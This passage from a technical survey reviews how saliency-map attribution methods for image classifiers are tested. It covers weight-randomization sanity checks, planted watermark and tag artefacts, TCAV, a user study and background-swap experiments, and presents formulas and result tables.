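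The choice of similarity score also matters for Grad-CAM. By SSIM, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals after randomization as those of guided backpropagation, even though Grad-CAM passed the test and guided backpropagation failed it.

### Why an edge detector looks convincing

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no network or training data, yet Adebayo and colleagues found that its output closely resembled some saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. A viewer who already knows that the picture shows a bird can easily read the bird's outline as the reason for the label.

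A very small network shows how a saliency map can end up marking edges. Suppose the network slides one 3-by-3 filter $w$ over a grey picture, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 where the filter's response is positive and 0 elsewhere. Away from the border, the gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1}a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}$$

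In a plain area all nine values of $a$ are the same, so the gradient is the same at every pixel. At an edge the values differ and the gradient changes, so the edges show up even when the filter is random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks, but they don't prove it.

For integrated gradients, another cause is the factor $(x_i-x'_i)$, the difference between picture and baseline, which carries the picture itself into the map. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, repeated the weight test on an Inception network with and without the factor. Without it, the maps looked random from about the third step on, and their SSIM with the original map was roughly half as high as with it. In a text classifier, where there is no comparable visual structure, both versions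 changed. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing maps with and without the factor. If it is dropped altogether, the scores no longer sum to the change in the output.

### Pictures with two objects

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the result of the weight test depends on the images used. Most ImageNet photographs and all MNIST images show one object in the middle. A trained network should rely on that object, and an untrained network may also respond to it because there is little else in the image. The two networks' saliency maps can then look alike even if the method is sensitive to the weights.

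They describe this as confounding. The task determines both what the trained network learns and which pictures the experimenter uses. To measure the effect of training on the map for a picture $x$, they compare maps across all the tasks $t$ that could include that picture:

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t\big[E(x;M_t)-E(x;M')\big]\,P(t\mid x)$$

Here $E$ is the saliency map, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$ and $M'$ is an untrained one. The original test covers only the usual task for each dataset. Yona and Greenfeld added tasks in which a trained network should ignore something an untrained network responds to.

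In one experiment, researchers joined two small ImageNet photographs into a single picture, one from a group of five classes that included "espresso" and the other from a group that included "baboon". The label was always the class from the first group, so a picture of an espresso and a baboon was labeled "espresso", and the baboon did not help predict the label. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on these pairs until it reached about 77 percent accuracy. With both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation, the map for the fine-tuned network highlighted only the espresso. The maps for a ResNet-18 with random weights, and for the pretrained network before fine-tuning, highlighted both objects.

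They also added shapes to handwritten digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. For the same picture, the maps highlighted the digit for one network and the shape for the other. They also trained a network to tell whole digits from half-deleted ones. Its guided backpropagation map for an ordinary whole digit looked clearly different from that of a random network.

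Guided backpropagation does depend on the model, since a method that ignored the weights could not produce these results. But this doesn't make its maps of ordinary photographs more informative. If the map for a junco looks the same before and after training, a user can't learn much from it about what training did. The new tasks also compare different networks, which is easier than telling two classes apart within one network. Guided backpropagation failed at that harder task for "cat" and "dog" in Selvaraju and colleagues' example.

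Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test, when done carefully, may be too weak to distinguish between the existing methods, not that guided backpropagation is a good method.

### Noise lowers the similarity score

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from a contradiction between two tests. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did badly on the weight randomization test, but they clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients when the researchers blurred the highest-scoring regions and measured how far the model's confidence fell.

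One reason is the way SSIM treats noise. For two patches $A$ and $B$ from the same place in two maps, SSIM includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances, $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance and $C$ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the score. A useless method that drew fresh random noise for every map would therefore do extremely well. Gradient maps look like static, so part of their good result may come from noise and not from sensitivity to the weights.

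In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) estimated how much noise affects the comparison by averaging each map over 50 noisy copies of the picture first. The similarity scores of gradient maps rose sharply, while those of guided backpropagation barely moved. However, the largest gap between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise seems to explain only a small part of the differences between methods.

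The same saliency maps can pass or fail a weight test depending on the similarity score. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a test of the SplitLRP method on a VGG-16 in which the last three layers were randomized. The maps before and after were practically identical by rank correlation (1.00) and HOG (0.99), but their SSIM was only 0.45 to 0.56.

### The order of the layers

Binder and colleagues also object to randomizing the top layers first. We can write the network as $f(x)=g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the lower part, still trained, and $g$ is the upper part, now random. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a patch of calm lake, no choice of weights in $g$ can make the output depend on that patch. A faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomization, so some similarity between the two maps is correct.

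Strong responses also tend to survive. Binder and colleagues consider two groups of activations of equal size, where every value in one group is at least five times as large as any in the other. They prove that the weaker group outweighs a positive contribution from the stronger one in at most about 6 percent of random draws of the weights. The regions that strongly activated the lower layers will therefore usually dominate the map, whatever happens in the higher layers.

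Randomising one layer also hardly changes the output of some networks. ResNets have skip connections, which carry values past a layer unaltered. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits remained strongly correlated with the original ones. The LRP maps barely changed, as a faithful method's maps should in this case.

They recommend using the test only to decide whether a map responds to the weights at all, and not to rank the methods that pass. (Randomised networks also serve as a control in mammography, as "Deletion tests and two audits in breast imaging" describes.)

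Randomising every layer avoids the problem of a trained lower part. Hedström and colleagues built a new version of the test on this idea. It doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel, but measures how much more disordered the map becomes:

$$q=\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat e$ is the map for the fully random network and $\xi$ is the entropy of the map's scores, which is high when the scores are spread evenly over many values. Guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient by this measure, reversing the original order. No method was best on every task, and in some settings Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad ranked slightly below a map of random numbers. These results make the new ranking hard to trust too. However, Hedström and colleagues report that the maps from every method they tested changed to some degree, so every method passes if the test is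 treated as yes-or-no.

### Object detectors

Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, applied the tests to three detectors. They made maps for the class of each detected object and for the position of its box, using guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad. For the weight test, they scored the changes by eye on 15 pictures. A method gained points if, for example, the texture of the map changed, and lost points if the random network's map still looked like an edge detector's output. The highest possible score was 7:

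| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

They conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the saliency method. This is partly because EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, and guided backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only at ReLUs, so the two methods are identical on this detector. For Faster R-CNN, the random network's guided backpropagation maps contained a checkerboard pattern, which also raised their SSIM with the original maps. The checkerboard shifted across the picture during the test, but the patterns still scored as similar under SSIM.

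### Vision transformers

Recent studies have extended the weight test to vision transformers, mostly to check a new method. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) reports that its maps for a small transformer called DeiT deteriorated as the attention layers were randomized.

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, tested a modified transformer, HiT, whose logit is a sum of contributions from separate patches. These contributions form its saliency map. Randomising the final classification layer lowered the correlation between the new and original maps to below 0.5, and randomising further layers changed the correlation little.

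Angelakis (2026), in *qZACH-ViT*, found a less clear result with a small transformer for medical images, which also has a built-in map. After he randomised the whole network, the old and new maps still had a cosine similarity of 0.963, so by that measure the map looks like it fails the randomisation test. But the most important tenth of the patches in each map overlapped by only 10.9 percent, compared with 10 percent expected by chance, and the rank correlation between the maps was negative.

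Cosine similarity can stay high despite such a change when all the scores are positive and close together. For example, patch scores of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 have a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the same scores in reverse order. Angelakis found that the cosine similarity for gradient attention rollout, a method that traces attention through the layers, stayed near 1 while the method's ranking of the patches deteriorated.

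### What passing proves

A method that passes the weight test produces maps that depend on the weights, but those maps can still mark the wrong pixels. For example, if a gradient map is shifted 50 pixels to the left, wrapping around at the edge, it changes just as much as the original when the weights become random, so it passes too. Jeanneret and colleagues take the low similarity as a sign that HiT's highlighted regions are what the model sees, but the test doesn't show this. The better argument for HiT is its design, because the patch contributions add up to the logit.

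*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore calls the weight and label tests necessary but not sufficient. If a network recognises ducks by the water around them, a map of the trained network could highlight the duck instead of the water and still change completely when the weights are made random.

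## Tests with planted artefacts

Researchers can tell that a saliency map marks the wrong pixels only if they know which pixels the network used, and nobody knows this for an ordinary photograph. They therefore plant an artefact, which is a mark or other change added to the training pictures so that it predicts the label. They then train a network on these pictures and check whether the map highlights the artefact. The check works only if the network depends on the artefact, and much of the disagreement about these tests is over how to make sure that it does.

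### Objects pasted onto scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects from ten classes, such as dogs and backpacks, onto scenes from ten scene classes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each kind of object appears equally often in each kind of scene. They trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene. Removing the objects reduced the first network to guessing but left the second at 95.5 percent accuracy, and greying out the scenes did the reverse. A good attribution method should therefore give the object a much higher score for the first network than for the second.

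Grad-CAM's saliency maps differed most between the two networks, while guided backpropagation's stayed similar. Yang and Kim also altered the pixels of a pasted dog until adding it hardly changed a network's output. In over 80 percent of pictures, most methods still scored the dog's region much higher once the dog was added. The exceptions were Grad-CAM and the plain gradient.

In another experiment, every bamboo forest had a dog and the number of other scenes with dogs varied. When only bamboo forests had dogs, Yang and Kim expected the dog to get a high score. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) object that the bamboo predicts the label just as well, so a network could ignore the dog. Removing the dogs lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97 to 78 percent, which suggests that this network used both cues. But every bamboo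 forest in its training data had a dog, so accuracy may have dropped partly because the pictures without dogs were unfamiliar.

Zhou and colleagues found a clearer case in a 2020 dataset that always showed dogs against one kind of background and birds against another. Its creators expected a correct map to highlight only the background. But a network trained on the dataset was accurate when shown the animals alone, the backgrounds alone or both together, so a map that highlighted the dog was not necessarily wrong.

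### Shuffling the labels

Zhou and colleagues make every cue except the planted artefact useless. Given photographs of two similar birds, the common tern and Forster's tern, they keep each picture's label with probability $r$ and switch it otherwise. A classifier that relies on the birds then has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r,1-r)$. With $r=0.5$, the labels are random and unrelated to the birds. The researchers then add an artefact, such as a watermark, to every picture that now has the first label. A network that gets nearly all the test pictures right must be using the artefact. With 200 test pictures, the chance of reaching 95 percent by guessing is less than one in $10^{43}$.

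The network can also use the absence of a watermark as evidence for the second label. Zhou and colleagues therefore define a region $R$ that contains every pixel the artefact could have changed, and count attribution to it as correct for both classes. Their measure is the region's share of all the attribution in the map, where $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$:

$$\text{share}=\frac{\sum_{i\in R}|s_i|}{\sum_{i}|s_i|}$$

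They trained 100 networks on pairs of similar species. Each pair got one of five artefacts: a blurred edge, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colours, a stripe of noise or a watermark. About 70 of the networks exceeded 95 percent accuracy. For those networks, the share should be close to 100 percent whatever the size of the region.

None of the five methods (gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently came near that. SHAP did best, averaging 69 percent where the region covered 40 percent of the picture. A map of random numbers would score 40 percent there. On average, SHAP gave a pixel inside the region about three times the score of a pixel outside it, but almost a third of the attribution still fell on pixels unrelated to the label.

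SHAP's results also depended heavily on the type of artefact. It did best on watermarks, where its share rose as the network became more accurate during training and as the text got larger. For the other methods and artefacts, these trends were weak or inconsistent. Zhou and colleagues point out that people need saliency maps most for artefacts that are hard to see.

The maps often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence. LIME, for example, can hide a watermark and record the effect, but it can't add one to a picture that has none. Someone who looks only at pictures without a watermark could therefore miss the real reason for the classifier's answer.

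### How much credit the artefact deserves

When $r$ is above 0.5, the bird carries some information again and a network may use both cues. Shapley values give a lower limit for the artefact's share. Without any information, accuracy is 0.5. The artefact alone raises it to 1, and the bird alone to at most $r$. If the artefact comes first it adds 0.5, and if it comes second it adds at least $1-r$. The average of the two, divided by the total gain of 0.5, is

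$$\frac{\tfrac12\,[\,0.5+(1-r)\,]}{0.5}=1.5-r$$

For example, if 80 percent of the labels are unchanged, the artefact should get at least 70 percent of the credit. Zhou and colleagues trained 120 more networks with different values of $r$. The share of credit that SHAP assigned to watermarks fell as $r$ rose, as it should, but the share it assigned to the other artefacts did not, even though SHAP is meant to approximate Shapley values. The comparison is somewhat loose, because the limit comes from dividing up accuracy over a whole dataset, while SHAP divides up the output for one picture.

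A share of 100 percent is also a strict standard. The measure sums absolute values, so thousands of faint specks can outweigh a bright watermark that any viewer would notice. High accuracy also guarantees only that the artefact determines the predicted label. The bird could still raise the logit from 6 to 7 without changing the label, and a faithful map would then attribute some of the output to the bird. But training on coin-flip labels does little to make a network use the bird, so this probably explains only a small part of the shortfall.

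### A hospital tag, a stripe and a blur

Zhou and colleagues knew where to look, but someone checking a new model usually doesn't. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help in that situation. They added an artefact to one class only in each of three datasets: X-rays of hands (to estimate bone age), X-rays of knees (to grade arthritis) and photographs of ten dog breeds. The artefact was a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background.

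They left the labels unchanged and tested each network directly by adding the artefact to pictures it had assigned to other classes. If more than 85 percent of these moved to the artefact's class, they called the network spurious. A normal network had to stay below 10 percent for all three artefacts and all classes. This check shows that the tag is enough to produce the answer in most pictures. It doesn't show that the hand no longer matters when both are present, although the map their tests treat as correct attributes the answer entirely to the tag.

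They compare maps with structural similarity (SSIM), the patch-by-patch score that the randomisation tests also use. Let $E_{\text{spur}}$ and $E_{\text{norm}}$ be the maps for a spurious and a normal network, $x$ an ordinary picture, $x^{+}$ the same picture with the artefact, and $G$ the map that marks only the artefact. The measures are:

- **Known signal:** $\text{SSIM}\big(E_{\text{spur}}(x^{+}),\,G\big)$. A high value means that the method finds the artefact when the user already suspects it and picks a picture that contains it.
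- **Unknown signal:** $\text{SSIM}\big(E_{\text{spur}}(x),\,E_{\text{norm}}(x)\big)$. Here the user has only ordinary pictures. A high value means that the flawed network's maps look normal, so nothing alerts the user.
- **False alarm:** $\text{SSIM}\big(E_{\text{norm}}(x^{+}),\,E_{\text{spur}}(x^{+})\big)$. A high value means that the map looks the same whether or not the network depends on the artefact.
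- **False alarm against the correct map:** $\text{SSIM}\big(E_{\text{norm}}(x^{+}),\,G\big)$. A high value means that the map marks an artefact the network ignores.

These are the results for the hand X-rays. The last column gives the known-signal measure for the blur, and the others are for the tag:

| Method | Known signal | Unknown signal | False alarm | False alarm against correct map | Known signal (blur) |
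|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. By that standard, all four methods detect the tag when the user knows about it, and none detects the blur. Guided backpropagation detects the tag best but also gives the most false alarms.

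The false alarms are the most worrying result for anyone who takes a highlighted tag as evidence that the network depends on it. With the dog photographs, the gradient's map matched the correct map slightly better for normal networks (0.76) than for spurious ones (0.71), so a highlighted tag was no evidence of dependence.

The unknown-signal column is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods don't reveal an unknown tag, but most of the values are low, which by their definition means that the flawed network's maps look different from a normal network's. The difference may have nothing to do with the tag, because gradient maps are noisy and two normal networks' maps might differ just as much. Comparing pairs of normal networks would have helped to settle this.

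### TCAV

Adebayo and colleagues also tested a method that doesn't produce a heatmap. TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user defines with examples:

1. Collect pictures that show the concept, such as X-rays with a hospital tag, and others that don't.
2. Run them through the network and record the values at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. Its weights form a vector $v$ that points towards the concept.
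4. For each picture of the class, calculate how the class's logit changes when the layer's values $h$ move a little in that direction:

$$\nabla_h S_c(h)\cdot v$$

The TCAV score is the share of pictures for which this number is positive. Adebayo and colleagues trained the linear classifier 100 times for each concept to make sure the scores weren't due to chance in a single run. Besides the artefacts, their concepts for the hand X-rays included the wrist, the two bones of the forearm and several finger joints, which a radiologist had marked.

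TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but missed the blur. It gave fewer false alarms than the saliency maps. But the scores for the wrist and the other medical concepts did not differ detectably between normal and spurious networks, so someone who never thought to test for a tag would see nothing unusual in them. A heatmap can reveal an artefact that nobody was looking for, as it did with the copyright tag on the horse photographs.

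### The study with 200 participants

To see whether explanations help people in practice, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Each participant rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals and told the other nothing. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, the most influential training pictures, or only the model's predictions. The table shows the median ratings:

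| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, no explanation led participants to reject the spurious model. With one, only TCAV did.

Still, among participants without a warning, all three explanations lowered the median rating of the spurious model from 4 to 3, and the differences were statistically significant. The influential pictures also lowered the rating of the normal model, so they mostly made people more sceptical in general. SmoothGrad and TCAV left the normal model at 4, which suggests they helped people tell the two models apart a little. But a rating of 3 is neutral, and it might not be enough to stop a hospital from using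 a flawed model.

The result is much less encouraging than that of the husky and wolf experiment. Participants in that experiment had an easier task, because they could notice a possible cue without deciding whether it was serious enough to reject the model.

### Explainer Divergence Scores

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reach a more favourable verdict. They first criticise the measures that Adebayo and colleagues used, because it is hard to know what counts as a good value. When they replaced the heatmaps with pure noise, the known-signal measure was still 0.965 and the unknown-signal measure 0.996. (SSIM depends on how the maps are scaled, which may be why Adebayo and colleagues got values close to zero for pairs of random images.)

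Cardozo and colleagues' own measure replaces the human user with a second classifier, which predicts whether an explanation came from a spurious network or a normal one. The score is its accuracy, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For each artefact, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks on simple pictures of shapes. They then trained the second classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each.

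The artefacts were a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole picture. With integrated gradients, the scores were 0.72 to 0.83 on dSprites, a set of plain shapes, and 0.99 to 1.00 on 3dshapes, a set of coloured scenes with one object. The second classifier did better than chance even on pictures that had no artefact and came from unaffected classes. In 3dshapes, the heatmaps of such pictures contained nothing a person could recognise as a warning. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations often contain substantial information about spurious signals, but in a form that people can't see.

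This doesn't contradict the user study, since both found that people miss the signal. It is also unclear what the second classifier detects. Cardozo and colleagues built "ideal" heatmaps that mark what each network should rely on. For pictures from unaffected classes that lacked the artefact, the ideal heatmaps gave a score of 0.49, because a spurious network and a normal one should both rely on the shape there. The real heatmaps did better, so those of the two networks must have differed in some other way. Training with an artefact may, for example, change the texture of a network's gradients everywhere.

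The second classifier needs many examples of networks known to have the flaw, and anyone who can produce them already knows about the artefact. To show that the classifier can detect an unknown signal, researchers could train it on networks with a stripe artefact and test it on networks with a square one.

### Networks built by hand

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) raise a different objection in *AttributionLab*, that even a network with perfect accuracy may use only part of a planted cue. They trained a network on pictures with informative objects in the centre and at the edge, and it reached 100 percent training accuracy using only those at the edge. A correct map would highlight only the edge objects, so a test that requires both to be highlighted would mark it as wrong.

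This affects the tests to different degrees. Zhou and colleagues require only that the attribution fall inside the altered region, so their test still works if the network uses only one letter of the watermark. The known-signal measure is affected more, because its correct map marks the whole tag.

Zhang and colleagues avoid the uncertainty by setting the weights themselves. Their main network names the most common foreground colour in a picture. For whole numbers, it can check whether a colour value $x$ is greater than $i$ with

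$$I_{>i}(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

which is 1 if $x>i$ and 0 otherwise. Subtracting $I_{>N}(x)$ from $I_{>N-1}(x)$ gives 1 only when $x=N$. The network does this for the red, green and blue values of each pixel, detects the pixels where all three match, and counts them. The count is the logit for that colour. Every pixel of a foreground colour therefore matters, and all of them matter equally.

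To pass, a method needs an F1 score of at least 0.5, which requires it to find most of the relevant pixels without marking too many others. Several methods passed or failed depending on their settings:

- **Integrated gradients and occlusion** passed when the replacement colour was the picture's true background colour, a very dark grey with the value 20 in each channel. With black, which has the value 0, integrated gradients failed.
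- **LIME** passed with segments from Segment Anything, a modern segmentation model, but failed with those from an older algorithm.
- **DeepSHAP**, a fast approximation of Shapley values, found the relevant pixels but often confused those that supported the answer with those that opposed it.
- **Grad-CAM** passed on the pixels that supported the answer, after Zhang and colleagues had smoothed the correct map to allow for its low resolution.

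The failure with black is striking because a difference of 20 out of 255 is barely visible. It suggests that an experimenter can't rely on these methods without knowing the right baseline, and a photograph of a duck on a lake has no true background colour to use as the baseline.

Few trained networks respond to one exact colour and ignore very similar ones. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't fully resemble a trained network, and they use it only to show that a method can fail. Passing the test is weak evidence that a method is reliable, because the method might still fail on a network trained to recognise objects such as ducks.

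### The same watermark with and without information

The newest large test again uses trained networks and measures how much a map depends on what the network has learned. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks on three versions of a set of cat and dog photographs. In the first, 80 percent of the dog photographs and 20 percent of the cat photographs had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of the photographs of each animal had it, so it carried no information about the label. The third had no watermarks.

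The networks trained on the first version used the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on new pictures with the same pattern, but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The other networks showed no such drop.

Clark and colleagues then divided the average score in the watermark's area by the average score over the whole picture. They tested integrated gradients, a gradient-based version of SHAP, two forms of LRP, and Deconvolution, a relative of guided backpropagation. For all three kinds of network, the ratio was about 2 on pictures with a watermark and about 1 on the same pictures without it. The watermark's presence explained 45 to 67 percent of the variation in the ratio, while whether it had been informative or uninformative in training explained only 2 to 3 percent. The networks trained without watermarks had the highest ratios.

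An edge detector produced similar results. Clark and colleagues also reversed the way numbers encode brightness, which leaves the picture unchanged. SHAP and one form of LRP then gave the watermark's area lower scores when the watermark was present than when it was absent. These methods seem to respond strongly to large pixel values, as expected of methods that multiply by the input or by its difference from a baseline.

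Clark and colleagues argue that LRP may have highlighted the copyright tag on the horse photographs because it was conspicuous, and that the tag only happened to be informative as well. Editing the photographs showed that the classifier depended on the tag, but the heatmap might have looked much the same for a classifier that ignored it.

Part of the disagreement is about what a saliency map should show. Clark and colleagues expect it to highlight features that are informative about the label, but a feature can influence the output without being informative. The networks trained without watermarks had an AUC of 0.90 on clean pictures and 0.87 when half of the pictures had a watermark, so the watermark affected their output and a faithful map should give it some weight. A network trained on the balanced data may also need to detect the watermark to ignore its effect on the pixels underneath.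 Clark and colleagues also used absolute values, which hide the difference between evidence for "dog" and evidence for "cat". These points weaken the case against the methods, but a user looking for shortcuts still can't tell from the map whether a watermark is informative or harmless.

### Do planted artefacts resemble natural backgrounds?

A hospital tag looks the same in every picture and predicts the label almost perfectly, whereas water behind ducks varies in colour and extent, and networks usually combine it with evidence from the duck. Most of the tests use networks that depend almost entirely on one cue, but the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet lost only 6 points when the backgrounds came from random classes. The tests with partly informative labels and watermarks are closer to the ImageNet case.

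Yang and Kim argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones too. This is reasonable for tags and watermarks, which are compact and conspicuous. But because such artefacts are easy to detect, success with them is weak evidence that a method would detect a background. *H-Sets* (2026) introduces a method that scores groups of pixels together, and shows it succeeding in such a test by marking a planted patch beside a handwritten digit instead of the digit. If conspicuous features attract attribution whatever the network has learned, some of that success may come from the patch's appearance.

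The methods missed the blur, which is the better model of a natural background because it covers a large area and has no outline of its own. Clark and colleagues found something similar when they made many animal pictures darker and many vehicle pictures lighter. Networks trained on these pictures relied heavily on brightness, and their AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when brightness no longer matched the class. But the share of attribution that went to brightness depended mostly on how bright the test picture was, and hardly on whether brightness had been informative in training. Calm water and clear sky are also large and fairly uniform, so saliency maps may understate a network's reliance on them, though neither experiment tested this.

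More realistic artefacts would help, and Zhou and colleagues suggest generating them with inpainting, so that the planted feature could be a natural-looking object or texture. Some newer benchmarks make the surroundings more realistic instead. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places small geometric shapes on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books and treats the shape as the correct answer. The networks reach about 99 percent accuracy on unseen scenes, which is good evidence that they use the shapes, although they may need only a corner to recognise a square. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) stamps a watermark on every training picture of the digit 6 and adds a second test set in which 20 percent of all digits have it. Comparing accuracy on the two test sets shows, without a saliency map, how much a network depends on the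 watermark.

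## Saliency maps when the background changes

Saliency maps are harder to test with natural backgrounds than with planted artefacts, because nobody knows in advance how much a network relies on a natural background. Swapping the background partly measures this reliance by showing how much accuracy the network loses. If saliency maps reflect the same reliance, they should change too. *Lost in Context* (Adhikari, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison and found that accuracy fell while the maps hardly changed.

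### The share of attribution outside the object

The study used five networks and five attribution methods: Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and FullGrad. Grad-CAM++ uses higher-order derivatives to weight the feature maps. Score-CAM uses each feature map as a mask and weights it by the resulting class score. FullGrad combines gradients from all layers.

The pictures came from two datasets, ImageNet-9 and ImageNet-CS. ImageNet-9 supplied objects on their original background, on black, and on backgrounds from other images. For ImageNet-CS, Adhikari and colleagues corrupted each picture's background with fog, snow, motion blur, noise or pixelation but left the object unchanged. They used only pictures in which the background covers more than 30 percent of the pixels.

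Their measure is the share of attribution that falls outside the object:

$$V_C=\frac{\sum_i A_i\,(1-M_i)}{\sum_i A_i}$$

Here $A_i$ is the score of pixel $i$ in the saliency map, and $M_i$ is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. Suppose a map has nine pixels. The object covers two, with scores of 4 and 2, while four background pixels score 1 each and the other three score 0. The background's share of the total score is 4 out of 10, or 40 percent. A map with the same score everywhere would give 78 percent, because seven of the nine pixels are background. Doubling every score would leave the share unchanged.

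### Accuracy falls but the share hardly moves

The table gives accuracy on three versions of ImageNet-9, followed by the average loss over the four changed backgrounds and the five corrupted ones:

| Network | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Loss, changed | Loss, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 95.9% | 89.6% | 83.8% | 10.0 points | 2.5 points |
| ResNet-50, trained on the nine classes | 95.8% | 90.7% | 76.2% | 14.9 points | 5.4 points |
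| ResNet-101 | 96.9% | 91.4% | 86.1% | 8.6 points | 2.3 points |
| EfficientNet | 95.4% | 86.2% | 76.8% | 15.0 points | 3.7 points |
| Vision transformer | 96.5% | 89.3% | 83.7% | 11.4 points | 2.2 points |

The 10-point loss overstates ResNet-50's dependence on the right kind of background, because the network also loses 6.3 points on Mixed-Same. Xiao and colleagues defined the BG-gap to cancel out the harm from pasting, and here it is 5.8 points. We would still expect some trace of this dependence in the maps. But among correctly classified pictures, the background's share stayed about the same whether the background was the original, one from the same class or one from a different class.

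This is weaker evidence against the maps than it seems. The pictures a network still classifies correctly on a random background are those where the background mattered least. In misclassified pictures, the background's share was about 20 percent higher on ImageNet-9 and 10 percent higher on ImageNet-CS. Adhikari and colleagues always explained the network's top prediction, so if the network labels a dog "insect" because the dog is on a background from an insect picture, a faithful map for "insect" should mark the background.

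These errors would barely change an average over all pictures. On random backgrounds, ResNet-50's error rate rises from 4.1 to 16.2 percent. If the 20 percent means 20 percentage points and the shares within each group stay the same, the extra errors would raise the average share by only 0.121 × 20, or 2.4 points.

The maps also differed between the two ResNet-50s. With Score-CAM, the background's share was above 60 percent for the network trained on the nine classes and below 40 percent for the one trained on ImageNet. The network with the larger share also had the larger BG-gap, 14.5 points against 5.8, but two networks are too few to establish a pattern.

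Other results are harder to reconcile with the accuracy figures:

- **Blacked-out backgrounds.** More than 30 percent of the attribution still fell on the background when it was entirely black. Noise and a uniform average colour gave similar results, in both CNNs and the vision transformer.
- **Object size.** The share was similar for objects that filled 30 to 50 percent of the picture and for those that filled less than 20 percent. Behavioural tests show that the choice of background matters much more when the object is small.
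- **The sofa.** ResNet-50's predictions for one picture of a sofa followed the setting, with labels such as "lakeside", but the Grad-CAM map for the top prediction highlighted the sofa.

Adhikari and colleagues conclude from the second result that an object's size has little effect on how a model uses context. But because the object's share of the attribution stayed constant, the maps were much more concentrated on the small objects. If 60 percent of the attribution falls on the object, an object covering 15 percent of the picture gets four times the average score per pixel, and one covering 40 percent gets only 1.5 times the average.

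### Do the maps miss the dependence?

The obvious explanation is that the maps omit something the network uses. The final ReLU in Grad-CAM could be one reason, because it removes every region that lowers the class's score. If a random background hurts a dog's classification by providing evidence against "dog", that part of the map is blank, and the background's share of the saliency doesn't rise.

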